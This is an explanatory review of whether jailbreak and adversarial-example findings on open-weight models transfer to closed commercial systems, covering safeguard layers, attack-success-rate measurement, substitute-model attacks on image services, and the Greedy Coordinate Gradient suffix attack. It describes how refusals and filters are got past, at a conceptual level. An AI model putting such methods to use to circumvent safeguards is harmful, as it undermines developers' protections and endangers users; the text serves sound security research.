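# Do security findings on open-weight AI models hold for closed commercial systems?

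## Open-weight models, commercial systems and what transfer means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, anyone can download, run, inspect and change. Examples include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. A closed commercial system is a model that people can reach only through a company's app or programming interface (API), together with the instructions, filters and monitoring that the company puts around it. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most people who use AI use closed systems, but researchers develop most attacks and defences on open-weight models. They then test their findings on a commercial system or assume that the findings carry over.

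### Why researchers work on open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift if each piece of the input changed slightly. Security researchers call access to the weights white-box access, and access to only the inputs and outputs black-box access. Some attacks, such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, need gradients. This standard method for getting past a model's refusals adds a string of text to a request and improves it piece by piece, using gradients to shortlist replacements. Nobody outside the company can run it directly on a closed model.

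Attacking open models also takes little computing. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing several attacks needed, using a single graphics processor (GPU) for each run. Trying 200 harmful requests on one model took half an hour to an hour of GPU time with the simpler attacks, and three to ten hours with Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

A downloaded model also stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat an experiment years later. Commercial models change under the same name. OpenAI warns that the scores it now gives for its older models may come from later versions and differ from those published at launch. Closed systems also rarely offer what rigorous testing often requires. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists these requirements, including a model that does not change, the version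 from before safety training (the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests), and the raw scores the model uses to choose each word.

Longpre and colleagues also described a legal deterrent. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most of the sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. Companies have since let selected testers in, but researchers who send many attacks from an ordinary account still risk suspension. They don't face that risk with an open-weight model they run themselves, because it requires no account.

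### The parts of a commercial system

A request to a commercial system passes through several checks, only one of which is the model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a well-documented example. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biology help for users it has vetted, and it can switch accounts that look risky to a setting in which the model refuses more. The same request can therefore get different answers when sent from different accounts. A researcher who sends hundreds of attacks from one account may be testing a stricter system at the end than at the start.

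The input classifier comes next. It is a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens text and can block it. On Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI trained to reason about its rules decides whether to block the response.

The company also puts hidden instructions, the system prompt, in front of the user's message before the safety-trained model starts to answer. In higher-risk uses of Astra, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If a harmful answer seems to be coming, the system holds back the text until another check clears it. An output classifier screens what the model has written. Afterwards, OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds, sometimes by hand, and can restrict or ban them.

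Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most advanced models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways to monitor Google's models. But their scope can be narrow. xAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions such filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A study whose harmful requests concern insults or petty fraud may never trigger such a filter.

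A test through the API and a test of the consumer app do not reach the same parts.

| Part | Test through the API | Test of the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Reaches the checks on developers | Reaches the checks on consumers, including limits for minors |
| Input and output classifiers | Usually reaches those the company runs itself | Reaches them |
| Hidden instructions | Misses them; the tester writes the instructions or leaves them out | Reaches them |
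| Safety-trained model | Reaches it, with fewer other parts in the way | Reaches it together with everything else |
| Later monitoring | Reaches some of it, depending on the interface | Reaches the monitoring of that product |

Safeguards can also differ among a single company's products and programming interfaces (APIs). OpenAI runs a monitor that checks for agents exceeding their user's instructions. It covers ChatGPT and the Responses API, but not the Chat Completions API. OpenAI's developer documentation also distinguishes the cybersecurity safeguards on the API from the protections built into its coding product.

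The hidden instructions are the clearest gap. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and updates to it do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt but also uses unpublished ones, so an outsider cannot fully rebuild the app through the API.

The instructions a company adds to a model in its own product can measurably change the model's behavior. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political topics and found that it acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of answers through the bare API and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. But the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on claude.ai in long conversations about elections in which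 a simulated user pushed for rule-breaking. It behaved properly from start to finish in 93% of conversations on the API and only 87% on claude.ai.

Companies' own figures need the same care, because they often exclude the safeguards added around the model. OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests of Astra without the production safeguards and states that the tests measure "one layer of robustness". Anthropic tests how Claude behaves as an agent without the protections it adds in its products, unless it notes otherwise.

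When a system refuses a request, an outsider may not know whether the refusal came from an input filter, the model itself or the user interface, as Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024. This has since improved somewhat. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of the controls that AI providers offer, records that Anthropic's API now marks a refusal with a reason code, and OpenAI gave its invited testers feedback on which stage had blocked them.

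### Four terms for attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a model is trained never to reveal how a novel ends, a user who gets the ending by asking for it as a bedtime story has jailbroken it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. For example, small changes to the pixels in a photograph of a teapot might make an image model label it a tortoise, even though the photograph looks the same to a person.

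Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Someone might put up a few hundred web pages stating that teapots come from Portugal, hoping that a company will train its next model on them and the model will repeat the claim. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a backdoor might write ordinary prose until a prompt contains the word "marmalade", and then answer in rhyme. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also change behaviour without a trigger.

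Outsiders can test some of these attacks on closed systems more easily than others. Anyone with an account can send a jailbreak or an altered image. To test poisoning, a researcher would have to get poisoned examples into the company's training data, which is rarely possible and could harm real users.

### Three senses of transfer

The surrogate is the accessible model on which researchers develop an attack, and the target is the model or system on which they then try it. In a transfer attack, they develop the attack on a surrogate and use it unchanged on a target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses the word in this sense, defining a jailbreak as transferable if success on the source model implies success on the target. But "the finding transfers" can also mean two other things, and an invented case shows how they differ.

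Suppose two developers train their models, the open-weight Fern and the closed system Heron, not to reveal the endings of novels. A researcher writes a program that repeatedly rewrites a question, keeping the versions that bring Fern closest to revealing an ending. After 40 rounds, Fern reveals one in reply to a version written as a letter from a forgetful librarian. The researcher sends the same letter to Heron 50 times and Heron refuses every time, so the attack has failed to transfer.

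The researcher now runs the program against Heron. After 300 rounds, it finds a quite different wording, a mock exam question, that gets Heron to reveal the ending. Anyone who had replayed only the letter would have wrongly concluded that Heron was safe. The method therefore transfers, meaning that the same procedure works when someone reruns it on the target. The researcher had also drawn a general conclusion from Fern, that training a model to refuse plain questions does not protect against disguised ones. This is true of Heron as well, so the conclusion transfers too.

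Researchers cannot run a method that needs gradients on a closed system, because they have no access to its gradients. They must instead replay attacks developed elsewhere or test on a substitute for the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a substitute. They optimised strings on one open model and replayed them on another, Qwen3-8B, which they treated as if it were closed. The strings worked on 15% of the requests, which measures transfer between two bare models. Qwen3-8B on a laboratory's own hardware has no account checks, input filter or later monitoring, so the figure does not show how often the strings would work on a commercial system.

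### How to read an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that count as successful under a stated rule. If a researcher sends 200 harmful requests once each and 40 get a harmful answer, the rate is 20%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because most studies report the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. A request that fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth can count as a full success.

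This makes the number of tries very important. If a request has probability p of succeeding on any one try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each of the 200 requests has a 20% chance, one try gives a success rate of about 20%, and ten tries give 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If instead 40 of the requests always succeed and the other 160 never do, the rate is 20% for any number of tries. Readers therefore cannot infer from the single-try rate alone what a persistent attacker would achieve.

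Chouldechova and colleagues found a flaw in a published comparison of two attacks. One scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the second had one. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers very random. The success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though that study used a different judge.

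Some companies now state how many attempts attackers get. Anthropic allows 15 in a test where attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The attackers' chance of succeeding at least once was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. OpenAI runs tests in which attackers adjust to the model's replies, and it counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

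The scoring rule also affects an attack's measured success rate. Angell and colleagues took ten answers to each prompt, had another model score them from 0 to 1 for harmful usefulness, and recorded both the average and the maximum. A prompt that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer scores 0.1 on the average and 1 on the maximum. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the same attack on the open model gpt-oss-120B succeeded on 90% of requests under a looser rule and 72% under a stricter one. Including harmless requests in the test set can also inflate the rate. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful.

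Most studies leave the scoring to an automated judge, and judges make mistakes. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

If two systems both give harmful answers half the time, a judge can be equally accurate on both and still make one look clearly safer. Suppose that on the first system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each target. This is a serious gap in comparisons between open and closed models, because the two may phrase their refusals differently.

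The success rate in a transfer study depends on which attacks are replayed on the target. Suppose a researcher attacks the surrogate with 200 requests and succeeds on 50. If the researcher replays only those 50 on the target and 20 succeed, the rate is 40%. If the researcher replays all 200, and 6 of the attacks that failed on the surrogate also work on the target, the rate is 26 out of 200, or 13%. Both figures are correct, but the 40% covers only attacks that worked on the surrogate, while the 13% covers every attack the researcher tried.

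### Why the errors run both ways

Results on an open model often, but not always, overstate the danger to a commercial system. The commercial system has filters that the open model lacks, though how much they stop has to be measured, and the open model may be small and easy to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested and on 73% against one 14 times larger. With simple ready-made disguises, success fell only from 99% to 94%, so how much a small model overstates the danger depends on the attack.

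Extra safety training can also make a model more resistant to one attack and more vulnerable to another. The same researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. The success rate of an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request fell from 98% to 75%, but that of Greedy Coordinate Gradient rose from 36% to 67%. Testing the original model with only Greedy Coordinate Gradient would therefore have underestimated the weakness of the version with extra safety training.

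Open-model tests can also miss weaknesses because a commercial system has parts the open model lacks, such as tools, connected accounts and its own hidden instructions, and an attacker can target each of them. Even if known attacks fail on the commercial system, a search for new ones may succeed. When OpenAI attacked Astra together with its safeguards, the jailbreaks it already knew produced no working exploits on its cybersecurity benchmark, but searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that did elicit help with writing exploits. Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

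## Attacks on commercial image-recognition services, 2016 to 2022

Years before ChatGPT, companies such as Google and Amazon sold image recognition over the internet. A customer sent a picture and received labels such as "dog" or "street sign", often with a confidence score for each, but could not see the model itself. Researchers already knew that an adversarial example made for one neural network often fools another, and these services let them test whether such examples would also fool a commercial system.

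### Training a substitute from a service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that ran on the servers of Amazon, Google and a smaller company, MetaMind. They used only the labels that the services returned. Their surrogate was a model they trained to copy the service, which they called a substitute. For a service that recognises handwritten digits, the procedure had four steps:

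1. Collect 100 or 150 pictures of digits and ask the service to label them.
2. Train a small model on the pictures and the labels.
3. Use the small model's gradients to find which pixel changes most affect its score for each picture's label, and make a new picture by changing the pixels slightly in that direction.
4. Ask the service to label the new pictures, add them to the training set, and train the small model again.

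The new picture is x + λ · sgn(∂F_y(x)/∂x), where x is the old picture, y is the label the service gave it, F_y is the substitute's score for that label, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and λ is the size of the step. Each round doubles the number of pictures, so 100 become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The substitute learns from the new pictures where the service changes its answer. When the researchers chose pictures using random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

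They then attacked the finished substitute with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction makes the model's answer worse. They set ε to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is a large change, but people could still read the digits.

MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits, against about 5% of ordinary ones. After 800 queries, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of altered digits and Google's mislabelled 88.94%, against about 8% of ordinary digits for each. With 6,400 queries and a neural network as the substitute model, both rates reached about 97%.

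Attacks could work even when the copy they were built on was inaccurate. Papernot and colleagues trained one substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of standard test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the attack images built on it.

These targets were relatively easy to attack because the researchers knew the task, the ten possible labels and the training data, though not what kind of model each service had chosen. They had uploaded a public set of digit pictures to each service, which then trained a classifier on it automatically. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers trained the Google product in Papernot's test on their own data, whereas Google trained its ready-made Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data.

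### Any wrong label or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested both kinds on five public models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 100 photographs that all five models labelled correctly, built attacks on one model and replayed them on a second. The second model mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the photographs under untargeted attacks, but gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time under targeted ones.

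To see why, Liu and colleagues changed a photograph step by step in two directions and recorded each model's label at every point. The models stopped giving the right label at similar points, which helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer. Beyond those points, their wrong labels differed. Across all the points, no model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a label chosen in advance would usually not appear.

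Liu and colleagues addressed this by attacking several surrogates at once. For each photograph, they searched for the altered version x that maximised the average probability of the chosen label t across four models, ¼ · (p₁(t|x) + p₂(t|x) + p₃(t|x) + p₄(t|x)). They then tested the altered photographs on a fifth model, which gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which of the five models they had held back. Untargeted attacks built this way made the fifth model give a wrong label at least 94% of the time.

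They also sent targeted attacks to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know.

| Clarifai's answer to the altered photographs | Attack built on one surrogate | Attack built on four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Labels unrelated to the true content | 57% | 76% |
| Labels close to the attacker's choice | 2% | 18% |

In one case Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog sled to pass as a rose hip, and Clarifai labelled it "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". They counted such labels as close to the target, judging by eye. The photographs built on four surrogates were also more heavily altered, with a typical pixel change of about 31 on a scale of 0 to 255, against 24 for the single surrogate. The larger changes may explain part of the rise from 57% to 76%, but they are less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, because larger changes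 alone had not made chosen labels transfer on the public models.

### Four services and 180 settings

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test, against Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined nine attack algorithms with surrogates that differed in design, depth and training, for 180 settings in all, which implies 20 surrogates. They applied each setting to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered pictures for object recognition and another 36,000 for gender classification.

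Scoring the answers was difficult because each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary. Amazon's service labelled one photograph of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would have counted this as a mistake. Mao and colleagues therefore listed the acceptable labels for each object on each service. They also ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

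An attack counted as a misclassification if the service no longer returned any acceptable label for the true object. It counted as a match if the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The table shows averages over the 162 settings that used surrogates from the ResNet family, a common design for image models.

| Service | Misclassification | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
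| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun's match rate is higher than its misclassification rate because a service can return both the right label and the wrong one. On gender, where Google offered no service, the averages ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

These are the rates for an attacker who picks a setting at random, so a skilled attacker would do better. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these rates, because the test covered ten kinds of object and a different threshold could change the order.

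Random noise caused misclassification much more often than the nine transfer-attack algorithms did on average. Mao and colleagues used no gradients. They raised or lowered every pixel value at random by a tenth of its range, and redrew the noise until it fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. The noise caused misclassification in 39.1% of cases on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS. The services were therefore partly just bad at classifying noisy pictures. An earlier study, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020), cites a similar finding that random specks over about 14% of a picture were enough to fool Google Cloud Vision. Without a noise comparison, a researcher may credit the surrogate with successes that any equally large disturbance would have achieved.

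### Which laboratory rules failed

Mao and colleagues also checked six rules of thumb that researchers had drawn from attacks between laboratory models.

| Rule from the laboratory | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Simpler surrogates work better | Failed. Three depths of ResNet did equally well on objects, and a middling depth of another family, VGG, beat both shallower and deeper versions |
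| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed. No family was clearly best |
| Attacks transfer better when the surrogate scores the wrong label far above the runner-up | Failed for raw scores. The gap in probabilities was a better guide |
| Allowing a larger change to each pixel helps | Held in part. The total change across the picture mattered far more |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Held in part. Match rates were low but clearly above zero |
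| Attacks that take one step transfer better than those that take many | Held |

The two studies' results on targeted attacks are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues chose target labels far in meaning from the true one, whereas Mao and colleagues accepted whatever wrong label the surrogate had given, which is probably an easier goal.

The one-step rule may also simply reflect how much each attack changes the image. The fast gradient sign method misled the services about 12 percentage points more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is much stronger against the surrogate. But Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that works, while the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between misclassification and the total size of the change was above 0.8. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini–Wagner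 might have done better with other settings.

A more accurate surrogate did not reliably help either. Pretraining surrogates on all of ImageNet made them about five points more accurate. On objects, it raised the match rate by about two points but lowered the misclassification rate by about two. Which service was attacked accounted for about 64% of the variation in misclassification rates, and the attack algorithm accounted for most of the rest. A misclassification rate measured on one commercial service is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the attack is identical.

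### Later attacks on the same services

Targeted attacks have since become much stronger. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) used one ResNet surrogate to make Google Cloud Vision return the chosen label for 342 of 500 photographs, compared with 232 for an earlier method. *S4ST* (2024) reports an average success rate of 69.6% across Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu with one surrogate and 91.7% with several, so Liu and colleagues' remedy still works. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single public surrogate and reports success rates of up to 84% on Baidu's image search, about 70% on the shopping sites Taobao and JD, and 53% on Google's image search.

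Lenient scoring raised some of these numbers. The 342 successes include every photograph for which the service returned the chosen label, or one with a similar meaning, anywhere among ten labels. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports success rates on Google ranging from 23% for the chosen label "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog". It also accepted "dog" for "bulldog", so an unaltered photograph of another breed could have counted as a success. *S4ST* checked for this problem by sending unaltered photographs to Baidu and scoring the results by the same rule, and none counted as a success.

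Results for untargeted attacks also need to be compared with the error rate on unaltered photographs. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which labelled only 60.28% of unaltered photographs correctly on average. An attack method from 2018 cut this to 31.05%. If every wrong label counted as a success, that attack would have a success rate of about 69%, but sending the photographs unaltered would have a rate of about 40%.

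The choice of attack and scoring rule also explains why published rates for one service can differ so much. *StyLess* (2023) reports untargeted success of 85.2% on Google Cloud Vision, nearly four times Mao and colleagues' average. *StyLess* used one strong attack and counted a success whenever the top label changed, while Mao and colleagues averaged over strong and weak attacks and required every acceptable label to disappear.

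### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Most papers in this field propose a new attack and report that it beats older ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 attacks and reran them under common conditions. They found that several newer methods performed worse than an older one. A 2021 attack called VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7% across their test models, while two later attacks of the same type averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers had compared their method only with attacks of a different, generally weaker type, which made it look good.

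Wang and colleagues also criticise tests on pictures that are never saved as image files. Inside the researcher's program, a pixel can take any fractional value, but a real attacker has to save the picture as an ordinary image file, which rounds the values and may stop the attack from working. They recommend saving the pictures before testing and reporting how much computing each attack needs, since many recent gains come from calculating far more gradients per picture. An earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), compared more than 30 methods for similar reasons.

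Tests on commercial services can be very small. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 pictures to test its attack on Baidu and reported an advantage of at least 5% over rival attacks, which is at least three pictures if that means percentage points.

The rerun also shows that the one-step rule, which Mao and colleagues confirmed in 2022, applies to the basic many-step attacks of that period and not to current ones. With the same limit on pixel changes, the basic many-step attack fooled its own surrogate 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the one-step attack. On a different model, VGG-16, the one-step attack did better, succeeding 54.6% of the time compared with 36.5% for the many-step attack. But the best recent many-step attack of this type reached 95.3% on VGG-16.

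Defences sharply changed the results in tests by Wang and colleagues. In one group, the targeted attack with the highest average success rate worked 80.5% of the time on VGG-16, but less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences tested. All the test models were public, so these figures do not show how well the attacks would work on a commercial service.

### What carried over to closed services

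Keeping their models secret did not protect these services. Attacks transferred to every service that Papernot, Liu and Mao tested, and training a substitute model worked directly on commercial systems because it needed only the labels they returned. The finding that image classifiers are easy to fool also held, but the advice about how to choose a surrogate mostly did not hold, and success rates varied too much between services to predict from laboratory models.

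Papernot and colleagues also found that testing a defence with access to the model's weights can make the defence look stronger than it is. They trained their own digit classifier to resist small changes and then attacked it. Attacks that used the classifier's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while attacks built on a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. The training had made the classifier's gradients uninformative near ordinary pictures but had left many of its errors in place, and the substitute's gradients still led to those errors. When the researchers trained the classifier against changes as large as those in the attack, the substitute's success rate fell to 1.31%.

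## Optimised text suffixes, from the 2023 result to current models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open-weight models to find adversarial suffixes, short and mostly gibberish strings of text that made the models comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The same suffixes also worked on the commercial chatbots ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, more rarely, Claude. Later tests did not support the conclusion many drew from this result, that a suffix found on one model would work on almost any other.

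### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient finds a suffix

An attacker can alter a photograph by changing each pixel a tiny amount in whichever direction the gradient indicates. But language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker altering text can only swap one token for another. The gradient gives a rough estimate of each swap's effect, and earlier programs had struggled to attack safety-trained chat models this way.

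Zou and colleagues did not search for a suffix that produces one particular harmful answer, because the answer could take many forms. They aimed only at its opening words, a phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. The search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −log p(affirmative opening | prompt)

The prompt is the request followed by the suffix, and p is the probability that the model starts its answer with exactly that phrase. With natural logarithms, L is about 13.8 when p is one in a million and about 0.7 when p is one half. The method relies on the fact that a model that starts by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it. The phrase restates the request because otherwise a suffix could get the model to agree to something else, such as telling a joke.

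Greedy Coordinate Gradient starts from meaningless filler and improves it one token at a time. At each step, the program uses gradients to shortlist replacements, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the swap that gives the lowest L. To find a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues summed L over 25 harmful requests and several models.

The main surrogate was Vicuna, an open chat model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. A suffix found on the smaller version of Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 new requests to that model. The same procedure reached 84% on Meta's Llama 2, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt, an older and very similar search method.

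### The 2023 results on closed models

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using the same two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then sent 388 new harmful requests to five commercial models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
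|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any success among the above suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

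People usually quote the numbers in the last row, which allow the attacker up to four tries at each request. With the single Vicuna and Guanaco suffix, the success rate on GPT-3.5 was 47.4%, compared with 86.6% in the last row. On GPT-4 it was 29.1%, but GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests without any attack, so the suffix added about 21 percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper gives somewhat different best figures of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

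The columns are not fully comparable either. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer each time and took one answer per prompt. For PaLM 2, a Google model, they took eight answers per prompt and counted the attack as a success if any was harmful. Joining the suffixes greatly raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the long string and responded with a request for clarification.

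Claude 2's low rate may not be due to the model alone. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface often gave no answer, apparently because a filter had screened the request first, and that the API had no such filter. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and expected their published examples to stop working.

### Why the suffixes carried over

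Zou and colleagues suspected that their attacks transferred to GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image models had shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its copy. Papernot and colleagues deliberately trained such copies of image services in 2016 to develop attacks, whereas Vicuna's developers had other reasons for training on ChatGPT's answers.

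The table only partly supports this explanation. GPT-3.5 was the easiest target for most of the suffixes, as predicted. But the Vicuna suffixes did almost as well on PaLM 2, helped by the eight answers per prompt, and adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Zou and colleagues thought some transfer might occur between any language models trained on similar text.

They proposed testing the explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4, and one of their own experiments came close to this. Among suffixes made on different surrogates, the one made on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a group of closed models. The explanation predicts that this suffix would work especially well on Claude, but the average cannot show whether it did.

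Searching for longer did not always help. During the first half of a 500-step search on the four surrogates, L fell steeply and success on the closed models rose. In the second half, L levelled off and that success began to fall. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, with the later swaps exploiting peculiarities of the four surrogates that other models did not share. Basic many-step attacks on image models had shown a similar pattern.

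An attacker can't use L to tell when to stop optimising, because the best moment depends on the target and L measures success only on the surrogates. An attacker who checks the target every few steps can find that moment, but is then no longer using a pure transfer attack. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes are more likely to transfer when they push the open model's internal activity further from the pattern associated with refusal.

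### The challenge from safety-trained open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They made three suffixes with each of the three sets of surrogates from 2023, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the plain request. On three models (Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and a version of Starling 7B), the average rise was zero.

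The developers of all three models had trained them for safety with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Many of the more vulnerable models had learned only by imitating example answers. Zou and colleagues had mostly tested transfer on open models that lacked this safety training, although their list included Llama 2.

Meade and colleagues then made suffixes on the safety-trained models themselves, but this did not help. Suffixes made on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Suffixes made on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average, or one more request out of the 25 tested. Each search had up to 24 hours, which they thought was more computing than an average attacker would have.

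They did not dispute the earlier numbers, but they objected to the word "universal". They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4. They called a search reliable if most runs produce a good suffix, and transfer consistent if a suffix works on most other models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient failed both tests. A paper that reports its best suffix on a few targets can be accurate without showing how often another attempt would work.

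Meade and colleagues put their closed-model results in an appendix because they could not interpret them. OpenAI might already have patched its models against these suffixes, and outsiders did not know which filters and hidden instructions the models were using. The explanation based on preference training is also harder to support because the suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained this way too.

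Meade and colleagues trained the version of Llama 2 7B from before safety training to imitate the answers of the safety-trained version. The resulting copy looked about as safe as the safety-trained version, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of plain requests across five tests, against 0%. But Greedy Coordinate Gradient broke the copy within a few steps, while the safety-trained version was slow and difficult to attack. An outsider who trained a surrogate on a closed model's answers might therefore get one that refuses the same plain requests but is much easier to break.

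*AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar difference between open models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, run directly on each model, succeeded on 5% of requests with Llama 3 8B and 77% with Mistral. The paper attributes the gap to Meta's safety training.

That resistance does not extend to stronger attacks. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B and on three sizes of Llama 2. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 54% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Meade and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one attack, and their finding about safety-trained models mainly reflects the limits of that attack.

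### Searching on the target itself, and the case of Claude 2.1

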